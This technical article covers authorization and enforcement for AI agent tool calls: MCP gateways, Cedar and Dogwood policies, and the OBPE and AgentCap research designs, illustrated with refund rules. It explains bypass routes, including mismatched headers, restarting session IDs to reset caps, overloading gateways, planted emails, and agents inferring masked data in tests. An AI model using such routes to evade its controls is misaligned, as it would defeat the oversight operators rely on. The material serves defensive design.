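The entries for ToolHive, a gateway for MCP servers, come from Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*. Those for Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, come from Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*. A shop that moved from AgentCore to ToolHive would have to rewrite both refund rules. Missing the 90-day prohibition would be the more dangerous mistake, because refunds on old orders would then go out without an error.

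### Tool names in HTTP headers

Until July 2026, a gateway had to decrypt an MCP message and parse its body to find out which tool an agent was calling. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's revision of 28 July requires the method and the tool's name to appear in HTTP headers as well:

```http
Mcp-Name: process_refund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

The revision also ends protocol-level sessions, so every request includes everything needed to interpret it. A load balancer or firewall without MCP support can now block the refund tool for one group of agents. Such rules mostly didn't exist before, Körbächer writes in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (2026), because parsing message bodies at the edge of the network was resource-intensive and many firewalls couldn't do it.

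The header and the body could name different tools. An attacker might write `get_order` in the header, which the gateway allows, and `process_refund` in the body, which the server runs. The Model Context Protocol requires a server that reads the body to reject such a message with error code -32020. Servers using older versions of the protocol don't compare the header with the body. A gateway that relies on headers should check the version and refuse messages that use an older one, or send them to software that reads the body.

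Körbächer's sample configuration leaves a gap in its version check. It sends calls with a European region header to a European server and checks the version on that route. Calls without the header go to a default route that has no version check, so an older client that omits the header avoids the check. He describes the version rule as an illustration to adapt.

Tool developers can also have individual arguments copied into headers. This works for text, integers and true-or-false values but not for the JSON type "number", so the shop could expose the refund amount in cents but not as $350.00. The release announcement promotes using headers to authorize calls, while the Model Context Protocol text that introduced them warns against trusting copied arguments in security decisions. Both can be right, depending on the argument. A gateway can check the refund amount against the $500 limit as long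 as the server confirms that the header matches the body. But a customer number is no more reliable in a header than in the arguments, so the gateway still has to compare it with the token.

Without sessions, a server that needs to keep information between calls can give the agent another value of this kind, an identifier called a handle, to pass back as an argument. The model can see the handle, so a planted email could contain a handle from another customer's case. Körbächer recommends that servers check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller.

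Tool lists now also carry caching instructions, which matter when a gateway filters the list. If the shop's gateway marks Dana's list as "public", a shared cache may give it to the catalog agent. The gateway would still refuse the agent's calls to tools it isn't allowed to use, but the agent would see tools that should have been hidden from it. Körbächer recommends treating a "public" label on a filtered list as a security bug.

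### The draft AuthZEN profile for MCP

AuthZEN's format doesn't specify how to turn an MCP tool call into an access request. The working group's proposal for this is COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN". Its first draft dates from February 2026, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that the working group had adopted it. At the end of July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, presented new drafts that split it into a general framework and a part for MCP, COAZ-MCP. Both must pass another formal stage before becoming final, so anyone building on them now should expect changes.

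Under COAZ, the developer of a tool can declare how its arguments fit into the access request. In the style of the July example, the refund tool's declaration might be:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub" },
  "action":   { "name": "$tool.name" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "$params.orderId" },
  "context":  { "agent": "$token.?client_id",
                "amount": "$params.amount" }
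}
```

A gateway fills in the values and sends the result to any decision point that supports AuthZEN. The declaration can use values from the call and the token but not from the order database, so the decision point would have to look up the order's age itself. The tool's developer also chooses which facts to send. That makes sense for the shop's own refund tool, but a gateway that accepts declarations from an outside company's server lets that company decide what the shop's policies can check.

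In *Updated COAZ proposal*, Auto De Medeiros (2026) wrote in March that some members of the group had hoped for standard names for MCP's actions and resources, which COAZ left out, apparently on purpose. The July draft partly meets this request with a fixed default mapping for each MCP method, but a tool can still override the default.

### The gateway, the runtime or the tool

Developers can put the enforcement point in a gateway, in the agent's runtime (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), or in the tool itself.

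| | Gateway | Agent's runtime | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All agents' calls that pass through it | One agent's calls, including local commands | Everyone who uses the tool, including staff |
| Added delay | A network hop and a decision | A decision | A decision |
| Refusal message | Usually general | Can help the agent replan | Can explain the facts of the order |
| If its decision point fails | Every tool behind the gateway is affected | One agent is affected | One tool is affected |

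The delays in the table apply when the decision point runs alongside the enforcement point. If it runs elsewhere, each design needs another network call.

A gateway is the easiest option to manage because one team can set limits for every agent in the company, including agents bought from vendors whose code it can't change. The gateway can also protect outside tools that the company can't modify. In its preview announcement, AWS promises that its checks keep agents within their limits without slowing them down, but it gives no measurements. Cedar's decisions take microseconds, so any noticeable delay probably comes from the network.

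The gateway's refusals tend to be less helpful. AWS's documentation shows a refused call that returns "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)" to the agent. This is accurate for request B, but the agent can't tell from it whether to lower the amount, ask a person or give up. AgentCore sends this text as a tool result marked as an error. According to Cerbos, the COAZ-MCP draft returns a refusal as a protocol error instead. A tool result is more likely to reach the model as text it can act on, whereas the agent's software may handle a protocol error without showing it to the model.

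A check in the runtime covers actions that never leave the agent's computer, such as editing a file or running a script. Developers usually add the check through hooks, which run their code before the runtime executes a tool. The OpenClaw demonstration works this way, and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also checks calls in the runtime. In Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, a policy permits a software release only outside the production environment, and the host program supplies the environment's name. The runtime can get such facts directly, while a gateway would need them sent to it.

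Runtime checks must be installed for each agent, and an agent without one runs unchecked. A script that the agent is allowed to run might also change the runtime's files or contact a tool directly. Runtime checks are therefore strongest where the agent's actions run in a sandbox, separate from the software that checks them.

The tool is the best place for limits on money because a check there applies to every request, whether it comes from the agent, the staff console or the nightly batch job. The tool can read the order's age from the database when it pays. A gateway decides slightly earlier, so if two agents request a refund on the same order at once, it might approve both before either refund appears in the database. The tool can prevent this by locking the order while it checks and pays. It can also return a message to the agent saying that the order is 120 days old and a person has to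 review it.

Putting limits in tools gives each tool its own copy of the rules, which is the problem that led to XACML. The shop can avoid this by having its tools send their requests to a shared decision point. But it can't add a check to another company's tool, and a tool called through a gateway may not receive the identity of the calling agent or user unless the gateway passes the token on.

The February COAZ draft calls it redundant for both the gateway and the server to query the decision point, but that is true only if every call passes through the gateway. The shop's batch job bypasses it, as would a script with the payment provider's key. For refunds, the shop should probably enforce both limits in the tool and use the gateway to decide which agents may call the tool. If agents can also run local commands, the runtime needs to check those.

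### When the decision point doesn't answer

Whichever placement the shop chooses, the enforcement point needs a rule for the case where it gets no usable answer. AuthZEN separates errors from refusals but leaves much of the response to the developer. For refunds, a cautious set of rules would be:

| Answer from the decision point | What the enforcement point does |
|---|---|
| Status 200, decision true | Releases the call |
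| Status 200, decision true, with an instruction it doesn't understand | Refuses the call and alerts the operators |
| Status 200, decision false | Refuses the call |
| Status 400, 401, 403 or 500 | Refuses the call and alerts the operators |
| No answer in time | Refuses the call and alerts the operators |

Products don't always document these cases. AWS's page on using a gateway with policies shows an allowed call and a refused one but not an outage of the policy engine, so the shop should ask AWS or test it before trusting the gateway with refunds. According to Classmethod, the Strands integration refuses every tool if it can't identify the user.

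The shop might allow harmless calls during an outage, such as looking up opening hours, because blocking them would inconvenience customers without making anyone safer. But it should list these exceptions tool by tool, because a general setting that allows calls during an outage would also allow refunds.

The response to the agent also needs to distinguish a policy refusal from a check that could not be completed. If the agent receives "denied" in both cases, it may tell a customer with a valid claim that she isn't entitled to a refund. If the response says the service is temporarily unavailable, the agent can try again later or pass the case to a person.

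Retrying can also pay a refund twice. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a broken response stream now loses the request in progress, and the client must resend it under a new ID. If the connection fails after the refund tool has paid but before the agent receives the result, the agent will repeat request A. The decision point will approve it again, because the amount and the order's age still satisfy both rules. The refund tool therefore needs a way to detect the repeat, such as a reference number that stays the same across attempts.

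Some teams may want a fallback for when the gateway is down. If the agent keeps a direct connection to the refund tool for this, and the tool has no check of its own, an attacker who can overload the gateway can get a $620 refund past the rules.

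## Rules that depend on earlier actions, from August 2026

The refund rules stop an agent from paying out $620 in one call (request B), but not from paying $310 twice on the same order, because the decision point has no record of the first call when it evaluates the second. This check is stateless because its result depends only on the current request and the facts supplied with it. A stateful check also uses a stored history of the agent's actions.

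AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives three more cases that stateless checks let through. An agent looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and sends money to it. Another places dozens of trades in a loop and exceeds the firm's risk limit. A third approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. Each call looks acceptable by itself, so the rules have to cover the sequence of calls. They might require a lookup before a transfer, cap a running total, or forbid an action once a certain other action has occurred.

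In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for rules that depend on earlier actions. AgentCore supports it under the name "temporal policies". According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Default deny still applies, and a forbid still overrides a permit, so the shop can keep its two refund rules and add a temporal one.

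### Events and operators

AgentCore records the calls in each session, a group of related calls, as events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | Fields from the call |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | It authorizes a call | Inputs |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | Inputs and outputs |
| `error` | A policy refuses the call, or the tool fails | Inputs |

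A temporal condition goes in a `when temporal` or `unless temporal` clause and describes the events to look for. If *t* is the current time and *w* is the length of the window, the main operators work as follows:

- `formerly within w E` is true if an event matching E occurred between *t* − *w* and *t*.
- `A since within w B` is true if B occurred in that window and A has held ever since.
- `count` gives the number of matching events, and `sum` adds up one of their fields.

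Dogwood builds these operators from a smaller core, metric first-order temporal logic, which can express when events happened and which values they contained. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter first evaluates the temporal condition against the history and writes the result into a field of the request's context. Cedar then makes an ordinary decision about one request, as if the policy contained a condition such as `context.approved_recently == true`.

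### Approval before a sale

AWS's documentation gives a policy that permits an agent to sell shares only after a matching approval. The numbers in the comments refer to the list below.

```
permit (                                          // 1
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"SellShares",    // 2
    resource
)
when temporal {                                   // 3
    formerly within 1h                            // 4
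    AgentCore::Action::"ApproveSale"::response {  // 5
        eventResource: resource,                  // 6
        input.stock: context.input.stock,         // 7
        input.shares: context.input.shares,       // 8
        output.approved: true                     // 9
    }
};
```

1. The policy grants permission. If its condition is false and no other permit applies, default deny refuses the sale.
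2. It covers one tool, `SellShares`, for any caller.
3. The condition that follows reads the session's history.
4. The approval can be at most an hour old.
5. The approval tool must have returned successfully. If a policy refused the call to `ApproveSale`, the history contains an error event instead, which doesn't match.
6. The approval must have gone through the same gateway, because AgentCore treats the gateway as the resource.
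7. The approval must name the stock that the agent now wants to sell.
8. It must also name the same number of shares.
9. The tool must have answered "approved". A successful call that returned `false` doesn't match.

Suppose the tool approves a sale of 100 shares at 10:00:

| Time | Call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | Sell 100 shares | Refuse |
| 10:20 | Sell 100 shares | Allow |
| 10:25 | Sell 120 shares | Refuse |
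| 10:40 | Sell another 100 shares | Allow |
| 11:05 | Sell 100 shares | Refuse |

The sale at 10:40 is probably a mistake, because the approver agreed to only one sale. Replacing `formerly` with a `since` condition would make each approval good for one use, by requiring that no sale has completed since the approval.

The policy also gives no protection if the agent can call `ApproveSale` and get `true` without a person being asked. The approval rule in a banking example from AWS's August post has a more direct weakness, because it checks for the word "approved" in the approval tool's input, which the agent writes. The documentation's version checks the tool's output instead. The banking rule also doesn't compare the approval with the trade, so an approval meant for a $26,000 trade would cover one for $2 million.

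### Several requirements at once

The same banking example has seven requirements, including that an agent must have looked up the market price recently, keep its trades under $60,000 per session, and get approval for any trade over $25,000. The post writes each requirement as a permit and describes a trade as going ahead only if all the policies permit it. But in Cedar and Dogwood, one satisfied permit is enough. The approval rule permits any trade under $25,000, so with all the rules in place an agent could make a $15,000 trade without looking up the price, even after reaching the $60,000 limit. Requirements that must all hold belong in forbids or together in a single permit.

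Two of the policies also contain errors. One is supposed to remove trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from the human advisor, but it uses `unless` instead of `when`, so it permits trades only once the advisor has been silent for 15 minutes. The other, the budget rule, adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of trades. A test that replays a short sequence of calls would catch both errors, and the post's tables of expected results would serve as test cases.

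Written as a forbid, a temporal rule can also enforce the 90-day limit without relying on the model for the order's age. If the agent has to look up the order first, the gateway records the order tool's answer:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 5m
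    AgentCore::Action::"OrderTool___get_order"::response {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
        output.within90Days: true
    }
};
```

For request C, the order tool returns `false`, so the forbid applies. It also applies if the agent skips the lookup or looks up a different order. The shop needs a permit for the lookup as well, because otherwise AgentCore would refuse the lookup and no response would enter the history.

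### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several calls in parallel, which can make a running total fail in a way that readers of the policy may not notice. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. One version of the rule sums `response` events and the other sums `request` events. The engine includes the current call's request in the total, but that call has no response yet.

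| Call | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |
| Money sent | | $6,000 | | $4,000 |

The two policies differ by one word. The first version has nothing to add up because no transfer has finished when the engine makes its decisions.

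The version that adds up requests works only if the engine finishes one decision before starting the next. If it evaluated all three transfers at once, each might be missing from the others' totals. AgentCore allows only one authorization request at a time in each session, which gives the requests a definite order but could slow down an agent that makes many parallel calls.

Counting requests also has the drawback that an authorized transfer that later fails stays in the total until the window passes. If the shop capped the total refunded on each order at $500 this way, and request A's $350 refund failed at the payment provider, the agent couldn't retry it, because the total would reach $700. The same refusal would prevent a double refund if the first payment had succeeded and only the reply was lost. For refunds, a wrongly blocked retry that a person has to resolve is probably better than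 paying twice.

Changing `response` to `request` doesn't fix every rule. The one-use approval rule can also fail with parallel calls, because two sales could both pass before either completes. But if that rule looked for sale requests since the approval, it would count the current sale and refuse every sale. It is safer for the approval tool to issue a number that the sales tool accepts only once.

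### Policy sessions

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each policy session, and a rule can't match events from any other session. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the application chooses a session ID and sends it in an HTTP header with each request. The gateway combines the ID with the caller's identity, so two callers who use the same ID still have separate histories. If the gateway doesn't authenticate callers, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history. Nobody can close a session early, but it expires after 24 hours without activity.

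The shop's choice of session determines whether a cap of $500 per order catches two $310 refunds:

| One session for each | Does the cap catch the second refund? |
|---|---|
| Request | Never, because the history is always empty |
| Conversation | Only if both refunds happen in the same conversation |
| Order | Yes, if the second refund comes within 24 hours and from the same caller |

AWS recommends starting with one session per conversation. At the shop, this lets a customer open a second chat and get another $310. Using one session per order prevents this for a day, but a customer who comes back two days later can still do it.

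A caller that picks its own session ID can also restart the count at any time, so AWS warns that a per-session limit isn't a security control against a determined caller. This contradicts the August post's claim that nothing the agent does can get around temporal policies. If the agent runs inside AgentCore and the first request came through the gateway, a signed token carries the session ID and the agent can't alter it. But an agent that runs scripts on the shop's own server, with access to the gateway's credentials, could send a new ID with every refund.

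A new session does less harm to rules that require an earlier event. The agent loses its approvals along with its spending record, so the approval rule refuses the next sale while the budget rule allows it. Similarly, a rule that requires a successful order lookup fails safely when the history is empty, but a rule that forbids outside messages after the agent has read customer data stops working, even though the agent may still have that data in its memory.

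The same thing happens when someone adds or updates a temporal policy, which ends the open sessions on that policy engine because the recorded history may not fit the new rules. The agent's next call fails with HTTP status 409, and the agent has to continue in a new session with an empty history. If an agent had used $4,000 of a $5,000 budget, an edit to an unrelated temporal rule would give it the full $5,000 again. The shop should make such edits when few agents are running, or move unfinished cases to a person.

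The August post says that AgentCore generates a session ID when one is missing, but the reference documentation says that it doesn't and that the request fails if the engine has a temporal policy. Refusing the request is safer, since a new ID for each call would leave every call without a history.

The quotas in AWS's documentation as of September 2026 are small:

| Quota | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
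| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |

By comparison, an engine can hold up to 1,000 Cedar policies. Temporal policies also require the gateway and all its targets to be in the same AWS account and region.

The gateway also has limits that don't depend on sessions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes per-user caps on requests, tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) and how long connections stay open. These caps work in windows of a second or a minute, so they can stop a runaway loop but can't enforce a daily refund budget.

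### Keeping a history that the rules can trust

A stateless engine can discard each request after answering it, but a stateful one needs a complete and correct history. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers expect anyone who runs the language to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for fields and actions, and durable storage. The operator must also prevent one customer's history from reaching another and decide how long to keep records that may contain sensitive data. AgentCore does this work for its users, but other organizations would have to build their own systems for it. AWS says that its open-source interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for authorizing real requests.

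The history also omits anything that doesn't pass through a checkpoint. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox that uses Dogwood for agents running on a developer's own computer. Shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints that share one history, so a rule can block web requests after an agent has read a customer file, whether through a shell command or a Python script. But if the user gives the agent direct access to that file, the history doesn't record the read, and the agent can send the contents out. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the checkpoints also add complex code, and a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy.

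The order of events is harder to establish when several agents work on one task. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, argues that such a system shouldn't be monitored as if it produced a single sequential log. One agent may have to decide before it receives information about another's action, even if a log later lists that action first. If one agent revokes approval for a share sale while another is making the sale, the log's order alone can't show whether notice of the revocation could have reached the selling agent in time.

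Checks may also take longer as the number of events in the history grows. AgentCore reports the time spent on temporal policies for each request, and the shop should look at this figure after a busy day as well as in a short test.

The biggest loss is formal analysis, because Cedar Analysis can't handle temporal conditions and so can't prove that an edited budget rule is no looser than the old one. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. The shop can still analyze its $500 limit per refund by keeping it in an ordinary Cedar forbid, which no temporal permit can override, and analyzing the Cedar policies separately.

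A newer AWS service, Greenlight, might restore some of the checking. In December, Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reported on a preview that uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules. A team can also see which recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. Greenlight sends policies to AgentCore and Strands Box, which both run Dogwood, but its proofs may not cover temporal conditions.

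### Counters in a database

The shop could instead store the amount already refunded on each order and supply it with the request. An ordinary Cedar policy can then enforce the cap:

```cedar
forbid (
    principal is Agent,
    action == Action::"Refund",
    resource is Order
)
unless {
    resource has refundedTotal &&
    resource.refundedTotal + context.amount < 500
};
```

Cedar denies the second $310 refund because it brings the total to $620. It also denies a refund if the database doesn't supply the total. The policy stays stateless, so the shop can analyze it and replay a past decision from one logged request.

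This moves the concurrency problem into the shop's own code. Two calls could both read a total of $0, and both refunds would go out. So the refund tool has to lock the order, read the total, get the decision, and add the new amount before releasing the lock. It can then pay the customer and, if the payment definitely fails, subtract the amount from the total.

| | Dogwood history | Database counter |
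|---|---|---|
| Which refunds count | Calls through the gateway in one session | All refunds, including those by staff |
| How far back | 24 hours in AgentCore | As long as the shop keeps the record |
| After a new chat or a policy edit | The count restarts | The count continues |
| A new rule about past actions | Usually a policy edit | Often new code and a new field |
| Formal analysis | Not for temporal conditions | Yes, but it assumes the total is correct |

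The database counter is the better choice for money because the shop wants the cap to last for the life of the order and to include refunds from the staff console. The shop probably records refunds already.

Dogwood is more useful for rules about the order of steps within one task. For example, a company may want to stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it reads customer data. With Cedar alone, the company would need code in every tool that returns customer data to set a flag, and more code to pass that flag to the decision point. It could instead write one `forbid` rule in Dogwood that checks for the earlier reads.

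## Decisions that narrow, hold or time-limit a call

All the decision points described so far return either allow or deny, and sometimes neither suits the shop. If the refund agent looks up order 5521, the order service may send back the date the agent needs along with the customer's home address and an internal fraud note. Denying the call would stop the refund, but allowing it would put the address and the note into the model's input. Neither decision suits Request B either, because a $620 refund may be justified if a supervisor agrees to it.

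In several research designs from 2026, the decision point can also trim a call or its result, hold the call for a person, or grant a permission that expires within seconds.

### Trimming requests and responses

Millstone and colleagues call their design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). It sits between the agent and the tools, like a gateway, and handles the tool's response as well as the agent's call:

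1. A connector, written separately for each tool, translates the call into an action, a resource and named fields.
2. The policies decide whether to deny, hold or permit the call.
3. OBPE can narrow a permitted call before sending it, for example by adding a condition to a search or lowering the number of records it may return.
4. The tool runs.
5. OBPE drops forbidden records from the response, removes or masks fields, and searches the remaining text for patterns such as passwords. The agent receives only what is left.

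OBPE drops records before it removes fields because deciding whether to drop a record may require a field that the agent shouldn't see, such as the team that owns the record.

Cedar decides whether to permit the call, and annotations on the policies specify the trimming. For the shop, a policy modeled on the published examples could read:

```cedar
@id("order_read")
@transform("allow_with_field_strip")
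@field_group("refund_facts")
permit (
    principal,
    action in [Action::"get", Action::"list"],
    resource is Order
);
```

The connector's schema would define `refund_facts` as the order's number, date and total. The agent could then look up order 5521 without receiving the address or the fraud note.

This works only if the connector has a description of the fields in a response. MCP tools can declare these fields, but most don't. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For most tools, the shop would have to write the description itself and update it whenever the tool changed.

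Trimming can also mislead the agent. If a customer has five orders and the agent receives two, it may tell her she has only two. A warning that some records are missing would prevent this, but would also reveal that protected records exist.

Trimming a write is riskier. The design includes an operation that lowers a number, which could turn request B into a refund of $499. The customer would get less than she asked for, perhaps without knowing why, so the shop would probably prefer to refuse the refund or hold it. The code supports the lowering operation, but neither released connector can use it.

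### Why a restriction can't widen access

The rule that an agent's policy can only narrow the data owner's policy covers trimming and holding as well as permits. Suppose finance owns the order data and a developer writes the refund agent's policy:

| Part of the decision | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $300 refund | Permit | Hold | Hold |
| Orders the agent may read | Paid orders | Customer 118's orders | Customer 118's paid orders |
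| Most records per call | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields returned | Number, date, total, email | Number, date, total, card number | Number, date, total |

OBPE takes the stricter of the two answers, requires both conditions, uses the lower limit, and keeps only the fields on both lists. None of these operations can produce more than the owner allowed. The developer listed the card number, but the agent doesn't receive it because finance didn't list it. If T(P) is the set of exchanges that policy P allows, then:

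T(owner and agent) ⊆ T(owner)

The order of the rules doesn't matter, since the lower of 100 and 20 is 20 whichever comes first. The tool's credential sets a further limit, because a policy can't enable a call that the tool itself would reject.

Millstone and colleagues prove this result under conditions that a real installation has to meet:

- Complete mediation holds for responses as well as calls, and the agent can't change its own identity.
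- The owner's policy denies by default, and the schema, the credential and any outside facts stay the same throughout the comparison.
- The connector really does require both search conditions. If it can't combine them, it has to deny the call.
- OBPE removes a field from a write only if the tool then leaves the stored value unchanged.
- A held call sends nothing to the tool, and an approval covers only the call that the approver reviewed.

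The result covers restrictions, not new permits. Adding a permit to the agent's policy can give the agent more access, up to the owner's limit, and adding one to the owner's policy can raise that limit. Unlike in plain Cedar, a new permit can also reduce what the agent receives, because when several permits apply, OBPE returns only the fields that all of their lists include.

A narrower search can also return records that a broader one left out. The first 20 paid orders might include none from customer 118, while a search limited to that customer returns two. The owner's policy already allowed the agent to read both orders, so the narrower search doesn't expand its access.

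### Holding request B for a supervisor

The shop could hold large refunds with a policy like this:

```cedar
@id("refund-large")
@transform("defer")
@approver("finance_lead")
@defer_timeout("3600")
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource is Order
)
when { context.amount >= 500 };
```

Request B would now wait for up to an hour, and the agent would learn only that the request is pending. Request A would go through as before, and the 90-day rule would still block request C. The released policies compare only text and true-or-false values, so the shop would have to test a rule about amounts separately.

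To hold a call safely, the system has to store the whole call and let only an authorized person decide. If nobody decides within the hour, the call expires and counts as denied, even if an approval arrives later. If the call is approved in time, the system sends exactly what it stored. It must also avoid sending the call twice, for example if it crashes just after the payment.

Dogwood's rule for share sales could let one approval cover two sales. OBPE's design ties each approval to one stored call, so the agent can't reuse the approval or change the amount.

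However, the published code implements only the first step. It stores part of the call, reports it as pending, and never sends the call, even after an approval. Millstone and colleagues write that Redpanda's production system handles the rest, but they report no test results for it. They advise treating a growing number of held calls as a reason to review the policy, because tired approvers approve too much.

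A hold also fits poorly into AuthZEN's true-or-false responses. If the decision point returned true with an instruction to wait, an enforcement point that didn't support the instruction could still release the $620. Returning false with a note that a person is reviewing the request would be safer.

### Testing OBPE on mock systems

Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks for agents that use Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for IT support. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and worked with mock versions of both systems, filled with invented records. The researchers ran every task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

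The comparison of agents with and without enforcement, mentioned earlier, uses eight of those combinations. The agents' prompts restricted them with six rules about handling data. A failure meant that protected data reached the agent or its answer, or that a forbidden change went through. A trial was "safe-useful" if the agent finished the allowed work without such a failure and without otherwise revealing protected facts.

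| Outcome | Rules in the prompt only | With OBPE | Weighted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 57.6% | 0.2% | 41.2 points fewer (27.7 to 54.9) |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% | not reported |
| Safe-useful | 22.0% | 58.9% | 21.8 points more (9.5 to 35.2) |

The weighted differences are smaller than the raw gaps because many tasks are variations on one scenario. The tasks fall into 35 groups; the largest has 12 tasks, and 23 have only one each. The weighted figures count each group equally, so they are the better estimate of the effect.

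The rules in the prompt changed what the agents wrote more than what they read. The share of trials with an exact protected value in the answer fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them, but the share in which protected data reached the agent fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. A separate model that reviewed the agent's messages did little to prevent failures, because the agent had already read the data by then.

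The drop in fulfilled tasks is partly deliberate. The policies were supposed to deny ten of the tasks and hold two, and the scoring counted all 12 as unfulfilled. Agents with OBPE fulfilled 90.0% of the tasks that needed no intervention and 71.7% of those that needed trimming. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

A further experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the protections one layer at a time:

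| Protection | Trials without a failure | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on calls, narrower searches and filtered records | 46.7% | 21.8% |
| Plus removing fields | 69.4% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking fields and guarding writes | 88.6% | 51.9% |
| Plus masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 63.0% |

With rules in the prompt alone, the same model avoided failure in 38.1% of trials. Deciding on calls and filtering records therefore helped only a little, and most of the gain came from trimming the contents of permitted records. Other tasks might give a different result, because 54 of the 71 tested were designed to need trimming. But a plain allow-or-deny gateway would be unlikely to achieve the 0.2% failure rate.

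The authors, all at Redpanda, wrote both the tasks and the policies. Language models judged whether the work was useful, and no human checked their judgments, but a second judge found a similar gain of 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2). Because of a defect, the mock systems mishandled some combined searches in 116 of the main trials. Excluding those trials changes the reduction in failures from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

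Agents could still infer some of the information that OBPE removed from responses. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent worked out a removed email address from the person's name and the company's usual email format, then included it in its answer. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. Rounding match counts or limiting repeated searches might help, but Millstone and colleagues tested neither.

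### Permissions that expire

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits how long a permission lasts. When an agent proposes a call, AgentCap checks it and issues a signed token for one action on one resource. The token also names the agent, the session and the stated purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

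In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The same kind of grant for refunds could read:

```
grant issue_refund {
  action: write
  resource: "orders/refunds"
  intent: [refund_damaged_item]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_order]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The `requires` line means the agent must already hold a valid token for reading orders. The `bound_params` line makes AgentCap check where the recipient came from. AgentCap refuses the call if an account number appears only in untrusted text, such as an instruction planted in a transaction record. It accepts the number if a trusted source, such as the user's instruction, also contains it.

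If an attacker steals a token, the short lifetime limits the damage. But the agent can request another token after using the first, so this grant wouldn't prevent two $310 refunds. The published grammar also can't compare an amount with a limit, so the shop would still need Cedar or Rego for the $500 rule.

The token's listed contents don't include the call's arguments, so the amount and the recipient seem safe only if the trusted software that requests the token also forwards the call unchanged. OBPE's approvals are stricter here because they cover the complete stored call.

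An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. The new token must keep the same action and resource, and its lifetime and number of calls cannot exceed the original's.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each denial or abnormal result. One denial lowers it to 0.56, too low for the grant above, and the agent would need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. This restricts a compromised agent quickly, but a customer who provoked one denial could stop refunds for everyone the agent serves. The shop would probably want a faster recovery or a separate score for each conversation.

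The evaluation used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt-injection attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
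| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only made the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments or fields that the policy authors had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted.

Each condition ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao fixed the AgentDojo policies before the test, but they wrote them from the benchmark's own tools and user tasks. The shop won't have a complete list of its customers' requests in advance.

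### Facts from a model, decisions from rules

The refund rules need an amount and a date, which software can read directly. A rule might also depend on something only the conversation shows, such as whether the customer or a planted email supplied an account number. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract such facts and leaves the decision to fixed rules.

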